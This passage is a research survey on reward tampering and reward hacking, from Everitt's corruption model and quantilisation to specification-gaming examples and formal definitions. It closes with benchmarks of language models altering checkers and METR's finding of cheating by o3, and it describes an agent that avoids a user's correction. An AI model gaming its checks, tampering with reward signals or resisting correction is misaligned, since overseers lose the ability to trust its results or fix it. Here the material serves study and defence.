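Later work has involved the designer more. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people write a separate reward for each training environment, and the method combines them into an estimate of the true reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for new environments that would reveal the most about the designer's aim. Some of the most useful ones did not look difficult, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars that led a simulated self-driving car to crash. In tests where a program stood in for the designer,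 the method recovered a good reward faster than choosing environments at random or by apparent difficulty.

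## When the robot can alter its own reward signal

In most of the cases so far, the sensors worked but the reward measured the wrong thing, as with the Roomba that had no rear bumper. A robot that can interfere with the parts that produce its reward raises a different problem, because a better sensor doesn't help if the robot can interfere with that one too.

### Wrong measures and disturbed measurements

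*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward tampering" only for cases where the agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. The agent can change the reward program, for example by rewriting its code, or change the information the program receives, for example by taping a picture of a clean floor over its camera.

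Whether a behaviour counts as tampering depends partly on what the designer intended. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but designers expect that. According to Everitt and colleagues, tampering begins when the robot changes the relationship between the world and the reading beyond the range the designer intended. The vacuum cleaner that earned 600 points by facing a wall is hard to classify because its camera still accurately showed what was in front of it.

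Two well-known examples are thought experiments. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any mess closes its eyes. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

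Blocking its own camera would make it harder for the cleaning robot to get around if it also needed that camera to navigate. But if a separate ceiling camera supplied the reward, the robot could cover that one and still see where it was going.

Some earlier cases come close to tampering. The hovering hand misled the people judging it, but the camera worked normally. R2D3 made a simulated wall sensor stick, but that sensor opened a door and did not compute the reward.

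### True and observed reward

The 2017 paper models the problem with two rewards. In each state s, the true reward Ṙ(s) is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses what the designer wants. The robot receives only the observed reward:

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

The corruption function Cₛ can differ from state to state. It leaves the true reward unchanged where the sensor works, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. Everitt and colleagues judge a robot by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than a robot that knew all the true rewards from the start.

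Ordinary sensor noise averages out over many readings, but the shower gives the same false reading every time. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) studies a case in between, where at each step there is a fixed probability that an arbitrary value replaces the reward. If that probability is small, most readings from any one place are still accurate, so a robot can learn by comparing them, whereas in the shower it has no accurate readings to compare.

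### Why no robot can do well in general

Everitt and colleagues proved that if nothing limits which states give false reward readings, or how false those readings are, no robot can be sure of doing well. Every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst possible policy.

Suppose a robot can stand in the kitchen, where it observes a reward of 0.8, or in the shower, where it observes 1. In one possible world, the shower reading is false and the true rewards are 0.8 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower. In another, the kitchen reading is false and the true rewards are 0.2 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. The robot sees the same readings in both worlds, however long it explores. The table gives the robot's true reward over 100 steps.

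| Steps spent in the shower | True reward if the shower reading is false | True reward if the kitchen reading is false | Larger regret of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 50 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The two totals always add up to 100, so whatever the robot gains in one world it loses in the other. Splitting its time evenly limits the regret to 40, half the worst possible regret, and no other choice does better. The proof uses the same idea. It pairs every possible world with one in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the observed rewards stay the same.

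A robot that avoids the shower because its sensor reading looks too good there is no safer than one that stays in it. Unlike people, the robot in this example doesn't know that a wet sensor is likely to be faulty.

### Checking one reading against another

Designers can usually say something about where the faults are. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are known to be safe, such as those where the robot is in the laboratory, and that at most q of the other states give false readings.

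Treating reward readings only as evidence about the true reward does not solve the problem on its own. Suppose there are ten risky states and two of them may give false readings. A robot that maximises the observed reward may choose one of those two. A robot that treats the readings as evidence can make the same choice, because it still has to settle on the state whose reading looks most promising. In the worst case, either robot loses 0.9 of a possible 1 point per step.

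An ordinary reinforcement learner learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other reading that could contradict the one it gets in the shower. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider robots that can also learn about a state's reward from elsewhere. For example, the house robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

Suppose that at most one place gives false readings, and that the robot learns of a reward of 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. If it learned each reward only on the spot, three possibilities remain:

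- both readings are correct;
- the shower reading is false, and both places are worth 0;
- the kitchen reading is false, and both places are worth 1.

If the robot receives reports of both rewards in both places and the reports agree, they must be correct, since a shared error would require both places to be faulty. If the reports disagree, the robot can tell that one place is faulty, but it needs a third place to tell which.

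In general, if at most q states give false reports, the robot can learn the true reward of a state by observing that reward from a safe state or from more than 2q states. If two states are faulty, observing from five is enough, because at least three of the reports will be correct.

The paper compares several sources of such reports. A person's careful evaluation, given while the robot is in the laboratory, can cover any state, and so can stories that show what people value. Watching a person act is less useful, because the person's choices mostly reveal the value of states a few steps away.

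The vote also works only if the errors depend on where the robot is. A supervisor who misjudges showers will do so in every room, so the robot will get the same wrong answer five times. Amodei and colleagues make a similar point about combining several rewards. They expect a combination to be harder to exploit than a single reward, but some behaviours may distort all the rewards at once. For example, three cameras on one robot will all show a wall if the robot parks facing it.

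### Choosing at random among good states

A robot without extra sources of information about its reward can reduce its risk by not always seeking the highest reading. A quantilising agent explores every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, picks one at random and stays there. If good states are plentiful and states with faulty readings are rare, it will probably pick a good one.

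Everitt and colleagues assume that at least a share 1 − δ of the states have a reward of δ or more, for every δ. (Half of them, for example, must be worth at least 0.5.) With |S| states in total, the list then contains at least (1 − δ)|S| of them, and at most q are faulty. The average true reward per step is therefore at least

δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|))

Raising the threshold δ makes each good state on the list worth more, but it also shortens the list, which makes the robot more likely to pick a faulty state. The best balance is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which guarantees a true reward of (1 − √(q/|S|))².

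With 1,000 states, one of them faulty, the threshold is about 0.97 and the list has about 32 states. The robot has roughly a 3% chance of picking the faulty one, and its average true reward is at least 0.94. A robot that goes wherever the reading is highest could spend all its time in the faulty state and earn no true reward.

Everitt and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid of 25 squares. One faulty square showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The goal squares had a reward of 0.9, and the empty squares had a reward of 0.1. The table gives average rewards per step after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

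| Learner | Observed reward, 4 goals | True reward, 4 goals | True reward, 1 goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.05 |

With four goals, choosing at random among the five high-scoring squares would find a goal four times out of five and give an average of 0.72, close to the measured results. With one goal, there are as many faulty squares as goals, so choosing at random would give an average of 0.45, and the measured results were all below that.

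The runs also differ widely, which the averages don't show. Quantilising makes failure less likely but no less complete, because a robot that happens to pick the faulty square stays there. The simple method also requires a robot that can stay in any state and collect reward there, which a walking robot cannot do. Everitt and colleagues give a general version for other tasks but call it unsuitable for practical use.

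### Judging a plan by the current reward

Another approach removes the incentive to tamper. The agent predicts a plan's outcome and scores it with its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function. Everitt and colleagues develop this idea in the 2019 paper and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that could rewrite their own code.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each diamond it brings to a goal area and loses 1 for each rock, and can reach a switch that makes each rock earn a point instead. If it flipped the switch and delivered three rocks, the altered reward would give it 3 points. The present reward gives this plan −3, so the agent rejects it.

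The same reasoning can make an agent resist correction. In one of the paper's examples, the reward program mistakenly favours rocks, and a visit to the user would fix it. An agent that considers how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The paper's solution is an agent that plans as if its current reward function would always control its actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switch, so it ends up collecting diamonds.

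This protects the reward program but not the camera. To deal with tampering with the camera, Everitt and colleagues discuss computing the reward from the agent's estimate of the state of the world. A cleaning robot that covered its camera would still estimate that the floor was dirty, so it would gain nothing. The reward program must then interpret that estimate correctly, which is difficult if the estimate is a list of numbers inside a neural network.

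### Three simulated robots with built-in faults

In June 2026, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea of judging by the current reward into a practical training method. They tested it on four grid worlds and three standard simulated robots. The researchers deliberately built a fault into each robot's reward:

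| Simulated robot | What triggers the false reward | Size of the false reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, with four legs | Total contact force above 400 while moving forward faster than 3.5 | 10 times the contact force |
| Reacher, an arm that moves its tip to a target | Tip stays in one small region for 15 steps in a row | 50 points, once |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Front tip lower than −0.23 while running faster than 6 | 1 point per millimetre below zero |

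The Ant's fault imitates a saturated motion sensor. A hard impact can exceed the largest value an accelerometer can report. A program that estimates speed from the accelerometer may then overestimate it, and a reward for speed would encourage the robot to hit the ground even harder. In the experiment, a single hard step adds more than 4,000 points, while the ordinary reward for speed is a few points.

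In the Reacher task, a region acts as a hidden button that corrupts the reward while the arm holds it down. The HalfCheetah's fault imitates a downward-facing optical sensor that overestimates speed when too close to the ground.

### Testing an experience before learning from it

The method, called MCVL for short, checks suspicious experiences before the robot learns from them:

1. The robot first moves at random, which almost never triggers the fault. The program uses this experience to train a reward model and a value function, which estimates the return from then on.
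2. As the robot trains, the program compares each new reward with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, it stores the experience and carries on.
3. If they differ by more than a set amount, the program makes two copies of the learner. It trains both for the same number of updates (10,000 for the simulated robots), one with the new experience and one without it.
4. It runs both copies in simulation from the same starting positions, and scores them with the current reward model and value function.
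5. If the copy trained with the new experience scores at least as well as the other, the program stores the experience. Otherwise it discards the experience and returns the robot to a starting position.
6. The real learner trains on the stored experience, which also updates the reward model.

Suppose the Ant lands hard and receives 4,500 points when the reward model predicted 3. One copy learns to stamp for more points. The current reward model gives no bonus for stamping, so if this copy also walks less well, it scores lower and the program discards the landing. The program would keep a surprising reward that led to better walking.

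The second copy makes the comparison fair. In an early version, the researchers compared one newly trained copy with the existing policy, and the copy sometimes scored higher just because it had trained for longer. The copies also need many updates, since a single update changes the policy too little to give a useful comparison.

The method can guarantee a limit on the damage if its scores are accurate enough. Suppose every score is within 50 points of the copy's true return. If the copy without the new experience has a true return of 1,000, its score is at least 950. If the copy with it has a true return of 890, its score is at most 940, so the program discards the experience. In general, if the scores are off by at most ε, the program always discards an experience that lowers the copy's true return by more than 2ε.

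### What the experiments found

Opryshko and colleagues ran each method 10 times per task and measured performance without the false reward. The baseline, an ordinary learner that accepted every experience, exploited the faults. On the Reacher task, it consistently found the button once the arm's target happened to lie in the same region. On the Ant task, it performed worse than an "oracle", the same algorithm trained on a reward without the fault. MCVL performed about as well as the oracle on all seven tasks, although its average on HalfCheetah was slightly lower.

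A much simpler defence worked nearly as well on the robots. The researchers stopped updating the reward model after the random movement, and trained the policy on the model's predictions instead of the observed rewards. This matched the oracle on five of the seven tasks, including all three robots. The robot experiments therefore do not show that the elaborate test was necessary. The simpler defence failed badly in one grid world where the reward model was inaccurate. In one Ant run, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model, and its true performance collapsed.

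MCVL also takes longer to train than the baseline: 1.8 times as long for Reacher, 3 times for Ant and 4.2 times for HalfCheetah. Testing would be a larger obstacle on a physical robot. Each test on the Ant can use 200 simulated runs of 1,000 steps, which would take a physical robot almost three hours at 20 actions a second. The researchers replaced the simulator with a learned model of the environment in only one grid world, where it worked.

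The method also needs fault-free early experience. Random movement provided it here because the faults were hard to trigger by accident. If a robot's sensor were faulty from the first step, the robot would train its reward model on false rewards, and the test would then preserve the fault.

### Looking for a case on a physical robot

There seems to be no documented case of a physical robot learning to disturb its own reward sensor. The examples that Everitt and colleagues label as real in their 2019 paper include rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and people using virtual reality, but no robots.

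The closest robot case is in *A Walk in the Park* (2022), which trained a physical four-legged Unitree A1 to walk. In early experiments, the reward used the robot's speed along its own forward axis, and the robot learned to dive forward onto its head. A robot falling at 1 metre per second with its nose pointing straight down has a speed of 1 metre per second along that axis, although its speed along the ground is zero. The researchers fixed this by measuring the speed parallel to the ground.

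The dive came from a wrong measure, not from tampering, because the reward followed the robot's movement as its designers had specified. But a legged robot's own movement can disturb its sensors. *State Estimation for Legged Robots Using Contact-Centric Leg Odometry* (2019) reports that foot impacts add a lot of noise to the accelerometer signal. In *Gait in Eight* (2025), another project that trained a physical four-legged robot, the main reward depended on a speed estimate that combined accelerometer readings with leg movements. Estimates from the accelerometer alone drifted from the true speed within seconds.

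The fault in the simulated Ant is plausible, but the evidence from these robots suggests the opposite error, since both walking projects found that their combined speed estimates were systematically too low. Such an estimate can still reward the wrong gait if it underestimates speed less for some gaits than for others, but neither project reports a robot exploiting this.

### Whether good engineering is enough

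An engineer might reply that these problems don't require a new learning method. A sensor with a wider range would remove the Ant's fault, a cover would keep the arm away from the button, and waterproofing would fix the house robot. The reward program could also ignore readings at the limit of a sensor's range. In *A Walk in the Park*, changing how the program calculated speed was enough to stop the dives.

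Amodei and colleagues suggest testing the reward system thoroughly, proving parts of it correct and isolating the agent from its reward signal, as computer security specialists isolate untrusted programs. They also suggest deliberately leaving a weakness as a trip wire, which warns designers if an agent exploits it. But an agent capable enough to recognise the trip wire could avoid it.

Limiting the reward helps with only some faults. Capping the Ant's reward at 10 points per step would remove almost all of the gain from stamping. But a cap would not stop the cleaning robot from closing its eyes, because seeing no mess earns the same reward as a clean room.

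Isolation also protects the reward program better than it protects the sensor. A designer can put the program on a locked computer, but a camera used to score a room needs a view of the room, and the robot can block or change that view. Instruments separate from the robot are harder for it to disturb, but they are not always available. *A Walk in the Park* used a virtual-reality tracking system to measure speed indoors but had to rely on the robot's own sensors outdoors.

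In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to keep working indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They acknowledge that agents at the time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously. The record so far suggests that these defences are enough for a robot that learns one movement with a few motors. They are less convincing for a robot that can use tools, move freely through a house and reach the camera that scores its work.

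## How reward failures have been recorded, defined and measured

Many researchers know about the reversing Roomba and the flipped brick only because somebody collected and shared such stories. Two collections from 2018 include many of them. These collections show that reward failures happen, but not how often or under what conditions. Later researchers studied those questions using a formal definition and controlled experiments.

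### Two collections

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for stories to mailing lists in digital evolution, the field that includes evolutionary search. They received 90 submissions and published 32. The researchers who submitted the chosen stories became co-authors, so the accounts are mostly first-hand. Two of the collection's four categories cover failures, namely badly specified scores and software bugs that evolution exploited. The other two cover valid solutions that went beyond what anyone expected and results that resembled biology.

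Lehman and colleagues also explain why these stories had seldom appeared in print. A researcher who finds that a creature has exploited a bug usually fixes the bug, runs the experiment again and reports only the final version. Reviewers often object to papers that do otherwise. The stories therefore spread by word of mouth, which is prone to error.

The other collection is a public spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, began in April 2018 with 30 examples. It combined earlier lists by the writer Gwern Branwen, Irpan and others. Anyone can propose an example through an online form. Krakovna edits the summaries and decides whether each case is specification gaming or just a surprising result. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had counted around 60 examples. The highest published count seems to be "over 70", which Krakovna gave in AI Impacts' *Interview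 with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*.

An undated copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* has 62 entries, and 14 of them come from Lehman and colleagues' collection, so the two collections are not independent. Several entries involve simulated robots with rewards tied to an object. A four-legged robot that was supposed to carry a ball on its back dropped the ball into a leg joint and wiggled across the floor without losing it. A pancake-making robot threw the pancake as high as it could to keep it off the ground for as long as possible.

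### The boat race

The best-known entry is about a video game rather than a robot. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race.

The agent found a lagoon where it could drive in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than a boat can by completing the course normally.

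Krakovna and colleagues explain the case as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. In OpenAI's account, however, the agent trained on the game's own score, with no separate reward for finishing. Converting the rewards for hitting targets into potential-based shaping would therefore not have been enough, because every route would have earned the same total, leaving the agent no reason to race. OpenAI suggested learning from human players' demonstrations or adding a small amount of human feedback, but did not report testing either on the game.

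### What kind of evidence the list contains

About 25 of the 62 entries come from evolutionary search or simulated evolution, and about 20 from video games. Only two, Vamplew's Lego line follower and the Roomba, clearly involve a physical robot that learned. Two more involve electronic circuits evolved on real hardware.

The sources range from published papers to single posts, such as the tweet about the Roomba. An entry about an image classifier that inferred labels from where files were stored on a hard drive is based on a comment on the forum Hacker News. Several entries cite YouTube videos, which can show that a behaviour happened but not how many attempts it took.

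Some simulated cases could not happen to a physical robot. Lehman and colleagues describe soft-bodied creatures that evolved to have only a few cells. The simulator used longer time steps for small bodies, so the creatures' lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The force that pushed the cells back out also moved the creatures along. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases still matter because they come from a designer's false assumption. The designer of a real traffic-routing system could make the same kind of mistake by assuming that its software has no security holes.

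Deciding what belongs on the list also takes judgement. It includes a robot arm whose gripper the researchers had disabled. The arm hit a box in a way that forced the gripper open, then carried the box around. Its task was to move the box, so it did what was asked despite the disabled gripper. The list omits the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows, although that robot also met its stated condition in an unexpected way. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective way to separate undesirable tricks from welcome new solutions.

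### How cases change in retelling

The lesson of the flipped brick changed when the example was retold. Popov and colleagues reported that one intermediate term of their reward used the wrong reference point. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for the height of the brick's bottom face and do not mention the separate reward for stacking, so in their version the whole objective is wrong and flipping the brick fully satisfies it. They may well be right about the bottom face, since both accounts come from DeepMind.

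The bicycle also changed, from circling its starting point in Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 paper to circling the goal in the list. The entry names the paper as the original source but credits Branwen's web page for the example, and the change may have occurred at any step between the paper and the list.

Retellings can also add a motive. In the list, the robot hand that hovered in front of an object "pretends to grasp" it to trick the person judging. Training could produce this behavior without any such intention, as long as people misjudged the clips.

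### Why a list cannot give a rate

To work out how often reward design fails, a researcher needs to know how many rewards worked and how many failures nobody reported. The number of listed cases L depends on three things:

L = N × f × r

The number of cases on a list of reward failures equals the number of projects, times the share in which the reward fails, times the share of failures that reach the list. Suppose 10,000 projects produced 60 listed cases. If half of all failures were listed, the reward failed in 120 projects, or 1.2%. If one in a hundred was listed, it failed in 6,000, or 60%. Nobody knows the number of projects or the share of failures that are listed, so the list is consistent with either rate.

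The share r also differs between kinds of failure. A robot that throws a pancake at the ceiling makes a good story, but one that walks badly because of a heavy torque penalty probably goes unreported. The list's growth from 30 to about 60 entries in two years could therefore reflect more failures, more projects or more people who knew about the form.

Even people who search for failures can miss many of them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a search for cheating by OpenAI's language model o3. METR, which evaluates AI models, first inspected runs with unusually high scores on one set of tasks. When it found cheating on a task, it examined every run of that task and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and left the score low.

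Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their experiments surprise them. A survey would include uneventful projects, though it would still depend on memory and on what each person finds surprising.

### A definition of a hackable reward

Measuring reward hacking also requires a definition that does not depend on a reader's sense of what counts as a trick. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed one that compares two reward functions. Let J₁(π) be the average return of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its average return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

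J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and the real reward are hackable if moving from one policy to another can earn more proxy reward while doing worse at the real task. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. Ties do not count, so an unhackable proxy may give two policies equal reward even when one is better at the real task.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a value, and the robot's reward is the total value of the rooms it cleans.

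| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Pair of choices that the proxy ranks wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone above bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom above kitchen alone |

The proxy can safely leave out one of the three rooms here, but not two, because the two omitted rooms are together worth more than the one that remains. It can safely ignore differences in value only if they are small. In the last row, the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms combined, which the proxy cannot reflect.

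### What happens when policies can be random

The table covers only policies that always clean a given room or never do. The first row becomes hackable if stochastic policies, which clean a room with some probability, are also allowed. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. Cleaning the attic only when a coin lands heads earns an average of 0.5 under both rewards. The proxy therefore ranks the coin toss higher, although its true reward is lower.

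Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. A proxy that simplifies the true reward is therefore always hackable, unless it gives every policy the same return.

The argument is easiest to follow for policies that can remember a coin toss made at the start:

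1. Assume that two non-trivial rewards are unhackable. Some policy is then best under both, and some policy is worst under both.
2. Mix the two by following the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the average return rises steadily under each reward.
3. Any other policy π therefore matches exactly one mixture under the true reward and exactly one under the proxy.
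4. If π matches the 40% mixture under the true reward and the 60% mixture under the proxy, the 50% mixture is better than π under the true reward and worse under the proxy. That makes the rewards hackable, which contradicts step 1.
5. So π must match the same mixture under both rewards. This holds for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies without such a memory. It still holds among only those policies that score nearly as well as possible, or among only those that are almost free of randomness. It does not apply to a finite set of policies, such as the robot's eight possible choices of rooms, where a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward always exists if at least two of the policies lead to different behaviour.

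### What the theorem leaves open

The definition counts any wrongly ranked pair, however small the difference and however unlikely a learner is to encounter it. In the cleaning example, the coin toss makes the proxy with values 1, 1 and 0 hackable, yet a robot that fully optimises it cleans the attic and the bedroom and earns at least 2 of the 3 available points. The proxy that rewards only the attic is also hackable, and it can leave the robot with 1 point.

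The definition is also symmetric, so a behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward makes a pair of reward functions hackable, just as the reverse does. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so its reward's failure to credit that outcome does little harm.

The theorem therefore does not show that limited training on an imperfect proxy will make a robot worse, or how much training is safe. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked, and that people have usually avoided hacking in practice. They suggest future definitions that ignore small losses or weigh each wrongly ranked pair by how likely training is to reach it. They also considered only worlds with finitely many states and actions, whereas a robot's joint angles vary continuously.

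### Better learners, worse results

Experiments can partly show how far a proxy can be optimised before it fails. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them with a true reward that the agents never received. They then repeated the training with neural networks of different sizes, the largest having between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

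| Simulated task | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling some of the cars in traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Some proxy rewards included the right factors but weighted them wrongly, for example by penalising lane changes too little. Others used a different measure from the one intended, such as average speed instead of commuting time. One measured speed only near a motorway junction, a fault similar to that of the Roomba, which had bumpers only at the front.

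The clearest abrupt change came in a task where cars had to join a motorway from a side road and the proxy was average speed. Cars controlled by small neural networks merged and slightly slowed the traffic. Above a certain network size, the controlled cars stopped on the side road and never merged. For example, if 20 cars drive at 20 metres per second and all slow to 18 when another car joins at that speed, the average speed is 18. If the other car stays parked, the average is 400/21, or about 19, so the proxy is higher even though one car never moves.

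A designer who tested that reward only with a small network would have seen nothing wrong. Checking whether the proxy and true rewards were correlated would not reliably have helped either. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most of the cases they examined, including some where optimising the proxy did harm.

The researchers also varied measures of an agent's ability other than network size. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In traffic, more precise control of the cars' acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. Better infection data in the epidemic task had a similar but smaller effect. Each of these checks used only one task.

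Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they tabulated did little better than chance on at least one task.

The number of failures depends on what the paper uses as the true reward. In the diabetes task, the proxy was medical risk and the true reward was based on the patient's cost. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' extra insulin cost more than the prevented visits saved, so the result counts as a failure, though a patient with good insurance might prefer it.

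### What controlled experiments add

Pan and colleagues reported that four of their nine flawed proxies did no measurable harm. Lists of failures leave out such results because nobody submits a faulty reward that worked. In one Riverraid task, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, and larger networks also earned more of the true reward, the game score. The count of harmless proxies does not show that a few agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start while the game ran on.

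Researchers can also change one thing at a time in an experiment. For example, they can train the same agent at several sizes to see whether a weaker learner finds the same exploit, which an anecdote cannot show. The *CriticHack* comparison with a ground-truth reward used the same approach.

Five failures out of nine doesn't show how often reward design fails in general, because Pan and colleagues built the proxies to be flawed. None of their tasks involved a robot with legs or a gripper, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to such robots. Anecdotes are still useful for choosing what to test.

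Evaluators now directly measure how often language models hack their rewards when carrying out tasks with software tools. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with built-in shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering the function that checks the work. The models took these shortcuts at rates from 0% to 13.9%. A different 2026 test, by the security company Gray Swan, found a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The same test found a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Each rate has a known denominator but applies only to the scenarios tested.
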